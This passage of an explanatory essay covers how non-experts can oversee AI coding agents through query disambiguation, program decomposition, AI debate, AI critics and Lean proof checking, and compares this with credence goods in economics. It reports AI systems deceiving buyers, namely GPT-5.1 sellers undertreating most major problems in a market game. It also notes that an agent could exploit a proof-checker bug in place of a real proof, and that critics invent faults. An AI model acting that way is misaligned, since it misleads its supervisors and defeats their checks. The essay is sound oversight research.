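One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. The table below slightly extends the researchers' example.

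| Student | Pets |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |
| Ben Brown | Cat and dog |

Query A lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists, Alice and Ben. Query B looks for individual students who own both animals and returns only Ben. Zhong and colleagues point out that even experts find it hard to see the mistake in query A by reading it. But anyone can see from the table that there are two students named Alice and neither owns both animals.

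The system doesn't rule out query A after one answer, because people make mistakes. Suppose it starts with a 60% probability for A and 40% for B, and that people pick the right result 80% of the time. After someone picks "Ben", the probability of B is

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

A second answer in favour of B, on a different table, raises it to 91%. In the experiment, the system stopped at 90% or after three questions.

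Zhong and colleagues tested this on 240 requests with 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used the database language. The tables had only eight rows on average. The students' choices led to the right query 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the AI model's first choice. Database experts who wrote queries for the same requests without this system were also right 75% of the time. However, two of the researchers used their own system to establish the correct answers, which may have favoured it.

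The method also exposed questions the experts had overlooked. An expert's query for the youngest person in a table returned only one name even when two people tied for youngest. A non-programmer who sees such a table can say whether both names should appear.

The tax lawyer could judge a booking website in the same way. An agent could show her what happens when two clients click on the last free slot in the same second, or when one client types in the web address of another client's booking, and ask which outcome is right. This makes a hidden property of the site visible. Wang and colleagues recommend that coding agents give non-technical users previews and interactive summaries as evidence, as well as tests.

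But the method can only choose among the candidates it has. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the right query was missing from the list 12% of the time. If every version of the lawyer's site lets clients open each other's bookings, a search for differences between versions won't reveal the problem. Someone or something still has to think of testing whether a client can open a stranger's booking. A website also has far more possible situations than a database query, so a few examples check much less of its behavior.

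### Splitting the work into parts

Another approach still shows the code but divides it into pieces that are easier to assess. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, using 30 programming-contest problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Their system rewrote each faulty program as short functions, each with a description of its purpose, and checked that the outputs stayed the same. It chose how to divide each program using examples of which divisions had helped people repair code.

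The researchers had 11 experts, including six olympiad medallists, and 19 less expert programmers repair the programs.

| | Original program | Program in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 57% fully repaired | 90% fully repaired |
| Less expert programmers | 30% fully repaired | 63% fully repaired |

With this help, the less expert group did about as well as the experts did without it, and reached a given level of accuracy in 12 minutes instead of 40. Correcting someone else's work can be hard even with the relevant skill. The experts spent more than an hour on the original programs and still failed to repair over 40% of them.

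Dividing a program can also make an omission easier to see. In one example, the system gave two special cases their own functions, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing. This is encouraging because the marketing and sales professionals in Virk and Liu's study were worse at spotting omissions than wrong statements.

It is unclear how much the method would help a non-programmer. Wen and colleagues' less expert group could solve medium-difficulty programming problems, and the parts they had to judge were still code. They also knew that every program was faulty, and the researchers didn't test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook. It also isn't obvious how to divide the work. When people judged which of two divisions would help more, without trying to repair the code, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

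Checking each part separately can miss faults in how the parts work together. On the lawyer's site, the login and bookings pages might each work, but the bookings page might not check who has logged in. Zhou and colleagues' tree of questions divides up the planning in a similar way, and it can also miss a requirement that doesn't belong to any single branch.

### Debate before a non-expert judge

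In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because the opponent has the same knowledge as the liar and an incentive to expose the lie. If so, the judge only needs to follow the argument.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The AI debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Each debate had three rounds, and software marked every quotation that appeared in the story. The 21 human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

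They scored 78% when they had a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Training an AI system on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Khan and colleagues saw a related effect with a single adviser, where selecting arguments for how well they persuaded an AI judge made the judge less accurate. In debates, the same kind of selection made the judge more accurate.

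A single adviser is particularly risky for a novice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their original answer, AI systems were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. The systems were relatively less persuasive when arguing for false claims if people were already confident of the truth, but novices usually aren't. Confidence wasn't much protection, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

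The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked information but had the skill to use it. Anyone who could read English could have answered the questions after reading the story, so a debater could win by quoting the right sentence, and the judge would understand why it mattered. The lawyer, by contrast, can't tell what the website's code does even if the agent hands over all of it. Khan and colleagues warned that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence, because without it the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story.

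Later research suggests that this difference matters. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their participants two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation. This helped when the model was wrong but did not clearly improve results overall. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more favourable results for debates on disputed factual claims, with human judges reaching 70% accuracy and AI judges imitating particular kinds of people reaching 79%.

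In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave neither side a hidden text. Their 507 human participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules). Some participants held true general beliefs about each topic and others held false ones. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51% to 49%.

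The rise from 41% to 58% was statistically significant, but 58% is not high when there are only two answers. A debate that only left people guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%. With about 90 people in this group, the true accuracy after a debate could be roughly 47% to 68%. In another group, people read a debate and then discussed it with one another, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. That makes a real benefit more likely, though the increase wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

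Debate's advantage over a single adviser has some support from results with a current model and human judges, but the 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment seems to come from a task unusually well suited to debate. Judges' confidence also predicted accuracy better in that experiment. Among judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 94% were right, compared with 74% in Carro and colleagues' experiment. A supervisor in the second experiment who acted only when that confident would still have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

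Combining several people's judgments seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups, giving more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement, so the lawyer might do better asking a few colleagues for separate verdicts than holding a meeting.

An AI judge is cheaper than a group of colleagues, but AI judges had mixed results. Debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite research in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

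A debate about the lawyer's website would probably work best if the debaters had to produce something the lawyer could try. For example, a debater who claims that the access rules are inadequate could say that logging in as one client and changing the last digit of the address will bring up another client's booking. The lawyer can test that in a minute instead of having to trust one side. But if the claim is about how the site stores passwords, the demonstration may be as hard to understand as the code.

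### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that reads a piece of work and lists its faults. It doesn't need an opponent, and the supervisor can ask for a critique in one sentence. The critic that McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI pointed out the flaw in the "/safedir" function.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then rated different critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model to write critiques that would get high ratings. Each program contained at least one known bug, so a rater could tell whether a critique had found it.

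Both this critic and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to the human reviewers' in 63% of cases. The critic also found problems outside programming. When it questioned answers that one person had rated flawless, reviewers who saw the critique found a serious problem in 24% of them. Without critiques, a second person rated answers first rated flawless that poorly only 6% of the time.

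The critic's main weakness was that it invented faults. People working with it deleted some of its comments, so they invented fewer faults than the critic did alone, and they were about as thorough. But they were programmers, and the lawyer is not. A critic could report that the "/safedir" check fails when a file's name contains a space, which is false but would sound as plausible to the lawyer as the real flaw. If the lawyer passes every complaint to the coding agent, the agent may change code that was working. The lawyer can ignore complaints that seem unimportant, but may then miss the real ones.

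McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code, and the inserted bugs differed from those models make on their own. Current models can examine whole projects and run the code, so a critic can now often demonstrate a fault as well as describe it. This may be the more important improvement for a novice, who can use a demonstration to tell real faults from invented ones without understanding either.

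A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closer to showing what novices do with a critic's help. They paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers from GPT-4, again on law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half also got a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer. For a translation into Lojban, for instance, the list suggested looking up the two words the choice depended on.

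The list of questions did not make the freelancers more accurate, even though experts had confirmed that, for each wrong answer, at least one question was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

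Often fewer than half of the questions on the list were useful, so people may have spent their time on the rest. Or they may have found the right information and failed to see what it implied, and a list of questions can't make up for that lack of skill. The experiment doesn't show which happened, but it does show that a good question isn't enough if the supervisor has to find and interpret the answer alone. If the agent runs the test and shows the result, the supervisor has fewer chances to make a mistake.

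### When the agent and the critic share an error

A critic adds little if it overlooks the same things as the agent. The two may be copies of one model, and even different models have learned from much of the same text. As Wang and colleagues warn about tests, two checks from the same source aren't independent evidence.

Suppose a critic misses 20 out of every 100 faults. If three such critics made independent mistakes, they would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, or about one fault in 100. But if 15 of the 20 missed faults are ones that no critic can recognise, adding critics will never bring the number missed below 15. The lawyer would see three clean reports in both cases.

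In an older test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly judged whether its own programs worked in only 10% of cases on one set of contest problems. About four in five of the programs were faulty, so it had apparently approved most of the faulty ones. Dividing the programs into parts raised its accuracy to 43%. Current models are surely better at this, but in Deng and colleagues' 2026 experiment, asking an agent to review its own changes made almost no difference to security weaknesses.

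Using different models may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss debates after instructing some of the judges to hold false beliefs about the topic. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58% to 64%. Panels of copies of one model went from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance, and their minority judges gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no clear difference. The researchers had planted the false beliefs, so the result may not carry over to mistakes that models make on their own. Still, it supports the healthcare operator's practice of putting difficult questions to several companies' models more than it supports adding more Claude reviewers.

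Better models won't necessarily close the gap between the agent and its critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models became better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. It also cites a comparison of four supervision games in which supervisors succeeded less often as the systems they supervised grew stronger relative to them, even in debate, which did best of the four.

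The lawyer can at least find out whether a critic is bad by trying it on known faults, as the healthcare operator did with her tests. The lawyer could have one agent put ten faults from a public list of security weaknesses into a copy of the website, then ask a critic from another company to review the copy without telling it about the faults. If the critic finds only six, the lawyer knows not to rely on it when it reports no faults, though finding all ten wouldn't prove that it catches everything.

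## When can a machine do the checking instead?

An AI critic that reports no faults may have missed some. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, is much more reliable, and it works without any understanding of what the proof is about. But it can only check claims that someone has stated exactly.

### How a proof checker works

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls a definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier lines, "A" and "if A, then B". For example, if the list already contains "6 is even" and "if 6 is even, then 36 is even", the next line can be "36 is even". Anyone patient enough could check such a proof, but Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians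 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a serious theorem has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

The language most mathematicians use for this is Lean. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces it with the theorem that two equals two. With its proof filled in, the theorem takes two lines:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. The second line is the proof, and "rfl" refers to the rule that anything equals itself. If someone changes the statement to 2 = 3, Lean rejects the proof. An author who hasn't found a proof yet can write "sorry" in its place. Lean then treats the theorem as proved but gives a warning, so anyone who receives a Lean proof should check that it doesn't depend on a "sorry".

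Lean is a large program, but a small part of it, the kernel, makes the final check on every proof. If the kernel works, it doesn't matter whether a professor or an unreliable AI system wrote the proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a number of bugs in the kernel and in other checkers that year, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked. The standard precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug.

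### Someone still has to read the statement

A supervisor can skip the second line of the example but not the first. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

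People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is true but weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For a question that had been open since 1960, it proved only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem has been checked.

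Reading the statement can also be a big job, because it may rest on long definitions. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry that an AI company's system recently proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, presumably because a garbled version would most likely have been false. This evidence is reasonable but much weaker than the evidence for the proof.

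### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains the hypothesis as the claim that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half.

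Alpöge was a specialist. In the announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes at length in *Re*, Alpöge describes preparing for this problem since student days. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards the right full-scale version. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So even a specialist needed some way to check work that had got ahead of them.

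The communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, took one day to certify both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

| Question | What settled it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | Experts in Lean and number theory had read it carefully |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
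| Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

Only the first question required human mathematical judgment. The statement in Mathlib is that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A reader who knows the subject can check this in a minute, apart from the definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll had described the formal statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to fit the proof.

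Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. Rubinstein also explained in ordinary mathematical language why the formal statements mean what they should, which no checker could have done. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

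Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the first set of checks, as did Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The agent only started the checkers, so the result did not depend on its opinion. If it had, using an AI system to help check its own maker's proof would be a serious worry. Both mathematicians published files that let others repeat the checks, which takes under four minutes with the fastest checker on a powerful computer.

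Extra checkers protect against a bug in any one of them, but not against a wrong statement. If Mathlib's definition had contained a mistake like the one in Buzzard's example, and the result had still been provable, every checker would have accepted the proof.

The checks also don't explain why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that this one doesn't. Rubinstein has started a guide to the argument that reached 265 pages within two days and still rests on thirteen unproved steps. This objection matters little to a supervisor who only needs to know whether the answer is right. It matters more when people rely on a readable explanation that comes with the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result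 on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one, so the checker hadn't verified the argument people were reading.

### Can people without mathematical training get a checked proof?

Liam Price, who was 23 and had never been to university, gave ChatGPT a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. ChatGPT produced the proof from a single prompt. Price admits in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that he didn't know what the problem was.

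Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and told some experts. According to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Barreto also had the proof translated into Lean and certified, using software from the company Math, Inc. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman worked through the argument and shortened it. Lichtman said the original output was quite poor and needed an expert to sift through it.

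So Price didn't have to write the statement or judge it. Erdős had written it 60 years earlier, a public website listed it, and specialists confirmed that the proof answered it. Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) describes a similar case. A student named Grayzel, who calls people with only basic training "citizen mathematicians", solved another of Erdős's problems with AI, and Tao and other reviewers verified the solution.

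People who write their own formal statements are in a riskier position. The Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive contains an earlier claim to have formalised the Riemann hypothesis. After others pointed out problems, the poster admitted not having fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on where a function applies. Newcomers can easily make this mistake because a Lean function has to return a value everywhere, even for 1 ÷ 0, where it returns 0. The poster then shared a rebuilt version that reportedly compiled without gaps. The hypothesis stayed open until Alpöge's proof, so the new version very probably proved something else.

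Even a published question may need someone to decide what it was meant to ask. Colin Snyder, who built an AI system that attacks open problems in Lean, lists a solution to a problem of Erdős's about three whole numbers a, b and c. The posted question allows them to equal 1, but the theorem, labeled "intended statement", requires them to be larger. The change is sensible, because if all three are 1, the answer is trivially no. But someone has to know enough to see this, and to see that the change doesn't make the problem easier in a way that matters.

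Price was also lucky. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 of Erdős's open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. The best model solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the successes people hear about probably involved mathematically sophisticated users. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports a similar rate for another system, which solved 9 of 353 problems.

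But a low success rate matters much less here than it would for the lawyer's booking site, where a failed attempt often looks finished. As long as the statement is right, the checker rejects a failed proof, so a novice can try hundreds of problems and lose only money.

### Tests, type checks and formal verification

Programmers have three main ways to let a machine check software, and each guarantees something different.

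| Method | What a pass guarantees | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gave the expected result for this input, this time | The input and the right result |
| Type check | The program never mixes up certain kinds of data, such as a date and a price | A label for each kind of data |
| Formal verification | The program meets its specification for every input the proof covers | A specification in a formal language |

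A type check covers every run of the program, but it catches only simple mistakes. It will stop the booking site from storing a client's name as the date of a meeting, but not from storing the wrong date. Programmers can also switch it off in places. In the programming language TypeScript, they do this with the label "any", and Abramov compares Lean's "sorry" to it.

Tests can examine any behaviour, but only one case at a time. For example, part of the site decides whether two meetings overlap. If meetings start and end on whole minutes within one day, there are about a million possible meetings and more than a trillion pairs. Testing them all at a million pairs a second would take 12 days. A proof covers every pair at once. It can also cover every order in which two clients' clicks might arrive, including orders that ordinary tests often miss.

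Few programs have been formally verified because doing so has taken so much expert labour. Recent work in mathematics suggests that this may be changing. Hales reports that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, while Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Tools also exist for verifying ordinary programs in Lean, such as Velvet, which appeared in October 2025 according to Lean's website.

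Breitner's proof checker con-leche, one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement, given the usual foundations of mathematics. This is what people wanted to know in November. But the guarantee doesn't mean that con-leche will accept every correct proof, and a program that rejected everything would meet the same specification. When Sutherland ran the version bundled with Lean, it couldn't process the Riemann proof because it didn't support one kind of definition. A newer version accepted the proof.

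The guarantee also covers only what was proved. A proof about the booking site's code would not rule out a wrong setting at the company that hosts the database, such as the missing database rules that exposed Moltbook's users.

### Who says what the right answer is?

Each test needs a way to determine what the program should have done. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the test-oracle problem. A calculator is enough to check a program that adds up a bill, but if the program decides whether a client may still cancel, the only oracle is the lawyer's own rule.

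When one agent writes both the program and its tests, the tests check the program against that agent's own understanding of the rule. Suppose the lawyer says that clients can cancel up to a day before a meeting, meaning 24 hours, but the agent takes this to mean any time on the previous day. It writes code that lets a client cancel a 10 a.m. Wednesday meeting at 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and a test that expects this, so the test passes. A second agent that writes tests without seeing the code might read the rule correctly, or it might misread the same wording.

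The lawyer would notice the mistake at once if the agent described the test in plain English, because the test concerns the lawyer's own business. People can also write some tests without knowing the exact answer. If a client books a meeting and then cancels it, the list of free slots should be the same as before the booking, whichever slots were free. A novice can think of rules like this for the visible parts of a site, but would struggle to do so for password storage.

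Formal verification has the same problem in a stricter form, because the proof checker enforces the specification even when it is wrong. Suppose the agent translates "no double bookings" into "no two bookings have the same start time" and proves that the site meets this specification. The proof is valid, but the site still accepts one client from 10:00 to 11:00 and another from 10:30 to 11:30. The specification should have said that, of any two bookings, one ends by the time the other starts. It must also say that the site accepts any request for a free slot, since otherwise a site that refuses all bookings would satisfy it.

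This is again the gap between request and specification, which a proof checker cannot close. The lawyer probably can't read the formal version, and an English translation by the same agent may hide the error. The lawyer would be safer asking for the two closest bookings the rule allows, which would reveal the overlap.

In the Riemann case, the statement was reliable because experts had written and vetted it in advance for anyone to use. Specialists could in principle do the same for booking sites by publishing formal specifications of the access rules that many of them need. As with Andročec's security paragraph, a novice would still have to know which specifications to pick, and would also have to handle anything peculiar to their own site.

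### Work without a formal statement

Nobody can write down exactly what a correct result is for a lot of everyday work, such as writing a persuasive marketing article, replying tactfully to an angry client, setting a fair cancellation policy, summarizing a meeting well or making a strong legal argument. A machine can check parts of this work. It can confirm that an article is under 800 words or that a case cited in a brief exists, but not that the article will interest anyone or that the case was the best one to cite.

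Other tasks have exact answers that depend on facts outside the computer. A checker could prove that an agent correctly multiplied the price of an aquarium ticket by the number of visits, even if the agent had guessed the price. Likewise, no proof about a medical adviser's reasoning can make up for a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

Supervisors can be tempted to check only the part of the work that a machine can check and treat it as the whole, as happened with the healthcare platform's backup monitors. This temptation may grow. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, an agent's marketing article will soon have flawless citations and arithmetic, and a supervisor who checks only those will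 learn very little about whether the article is good.

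## Is it any different from hiring a human expert?

A tax lawyer's clients can't do the work they pay for. Few could tell whether the lawyer had found every deduction, just as few patients could tell whether a surgeon had chosen the right operation. Managers direct engineers and accountants whose jobs they couldn't do. If all these people get by without the expert's skills, perhaps a non-programmer can supervise a coding agent.

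The arrangements that protect clients and patients don't require them to learn the expert's job, so this objection is serious. But those arrangements work less well than we might hope, and some depend on the expert being a person.

### Services that the buyer can't judge

Darby and Karni named such services "credence goods" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A wine buyer learns how good a bottle is by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

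Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, list software among the prime examples of credence goods and note that economists use the term in two ways. Some use it for goods where the buyer can see whether the problem is solved, but not whether it needed that solution. Others use it for goods whose quality the buyer can't see at all, such as tuna that may or may not come from dolphin-friendly fishing. Both uses fit parts of the booking site, since the lawyer can see whether the calendar works but not whether it needed to be built that way, and can't see how good the access rules are.

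A seller can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), or charging for work they didn't do (overcharging). *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites an official estimate that more than half of American car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. These figures are old, and doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways. Still, they suggest that people who can't judge an expert's work often get more of it than they need.

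### What keeps sellers honest?

Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when a purely selfish seller would be honest. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and solving either is worth 10 to them. A cheap service costs the seller 2 and fixes only minor problems. An expensive one costs the seller 6 and fixes either. The seller posts a price for each service and only then diagnoses the problem. If they don't trade, the buyer and seller each get 1.6.

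Without any rules, the seller provides the cheap service and charges for the expensive one. The cheap service solves the problem half the time, so it is worth 5 to the buyer on average. If prices are whole numbers, the buyer will pay at most 3, which leaves the seller with 1. The seller would do better by not trading, so the market collapses.

Liability means the seller must solve the problem. The seller will still charge the higher price, but the buyer knows the problem will be solved. Verifiability means the buyer can see which service the seller provided and pays only for that. If the prices are 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 on either service and has no reason to cheat. In theory, either rule is enough, as long as buyers are alike and stay with the seller who diagnosed their problem. Competition lowers prices but doesn't remove the reason to cheat.

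Dulleck and colleagues tested this theory on 936 students, who played for money in groups of four buyers and four sellers over 16 rounds. In some groups, buyers could choose among the sellers and recognise those they had dealt with before.

| Rule for sellers | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved | The same share with competition and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
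| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% | 96% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 81% | 93% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability alone had almost no effect. Only about 4% of sellers' prices removed the incentive to cheat. Sellers most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which look fair because an honest seller would split the gains equally with the buyer. But at those prices the seller earns 4 from the cheap service and only 2 from the expensive one.

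Without either rule, competition and reputation together raised trade from 45% to 85%, but people gained no more overall. Reputation may have done little because buyers with a minor problem were satisfied whatever the seller did, so a good experience was little evidence that the seller had provided the right service. About a quarter of the sellers under no rule still provided the right service in all 16 rounds.

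### Managers who know the work

Managers are a weaker example than they seem, because many once did the work they now direct. The management researcher Amanda Goodall looked at the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties in 2009 and found that those led by doctors tended to rank higher than those led by professional managers. Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald also found that basketball coaches who had been outstanding players tended to win more games.

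These correlations don't show that expertise makes someone a better leader. A leading hospital may simply find it easier to recruit a distinguished doctor. If expert leaders do get better results, they may do so by setting better goals and recognising poor work, which would help someone supervising an agent, or by attracting good staff who respect them, which wouldn't. Even expert leaders rely on people whose skills they lack. A heart surgeon who runs a hospital, for example, can't do most of the work in its cancer ward.

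### How can a layperson choose an expert?

Suppose two security consultants disagree about whether the booking site is safe. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use in such a case.

| Evidence | What the lawyer could look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One consultant answers every objection and the other doesn't | A practised speaker can sound better informed |
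| Agreement | Other specialists take the same side | They may all be repeating one source |
| Credentials | Degrees, accreditation, ratings from other experts | The examiners may share the field's mistakes |
| Interests | One consultant profits from the advice | A whole profession can have the same bias |
| Track record | One consultant's earlier advice turned out well | A layperson often can't find out |

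An expert's interests are often easy to discover and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but on the day anyone can see whether the astronomer was right. A person who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works again. Track records are good evidence about the visible properties of software, but the lawyer may never find out whether the site stored its passwords safely.

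An agent's arguments are probably weaker evidence than a person's, because a language model can argue fluently for almost anything. An agent also doesn't profit from its advice the way a human expert might, but the company that sells it may, and a developer can change what the agent aims for.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers in the credence-goods game. Without liability, sellers given no objective or told to maximise their own earnings undertreated 87 to 100% of major problems over 16 rounds. Sellers told to care about fairness or joint earnings undertreated at most 13%. Human sellers in the same conditions had undertreated 36 to 73%.

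This shows how much an agent's honesty can depend on an instruction the buyer never sees. It doesn't show that coding agents skip backups for profit, because the model was playing a game and had instructions to find a strategy. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), Erlei also let human sellers delegate to an AI system and choose its objective. Markets became much more efficient, but only when buyers could see that objective.

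### Liability and licensing

Baum and colleagues argue that theories of managing people apply only partly to AI agents. Economists' theory of delegation assumes that workers have their own interests, which rewards and penalties can align with the supervisor's. An AI agent may deviate from its supervisor's wishes for other reasons, such as dispositions it developed in training. The supervisor can't fine the agent, but can still limit what it may do and require it to report on its work.

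Liability can still work through the company that sells the agent. If the company had to pay for exposed data, it would have a reason to test access rules before release. Buyers also seem to respond to such protection. Erlei had people play one round against an older AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximise its own side's earnings. Without rules, 44 to 50% of people approached an AI seller, while 66% approached a human seller. With liability, the share was about 78% for both.

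The rules of these experiments made undertreatment impossible, but real liability depends on proving that it happened. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a badly repaired machine may run for a while, and may later break for unrelated reasons. An owner who expects full compensation also has less reason to look after the machine. Software can make these problems worse. A missing access rule may go unnoticed for years, and by then the lawyer may have asked for 50 more changes, any of which could have removed the rule.

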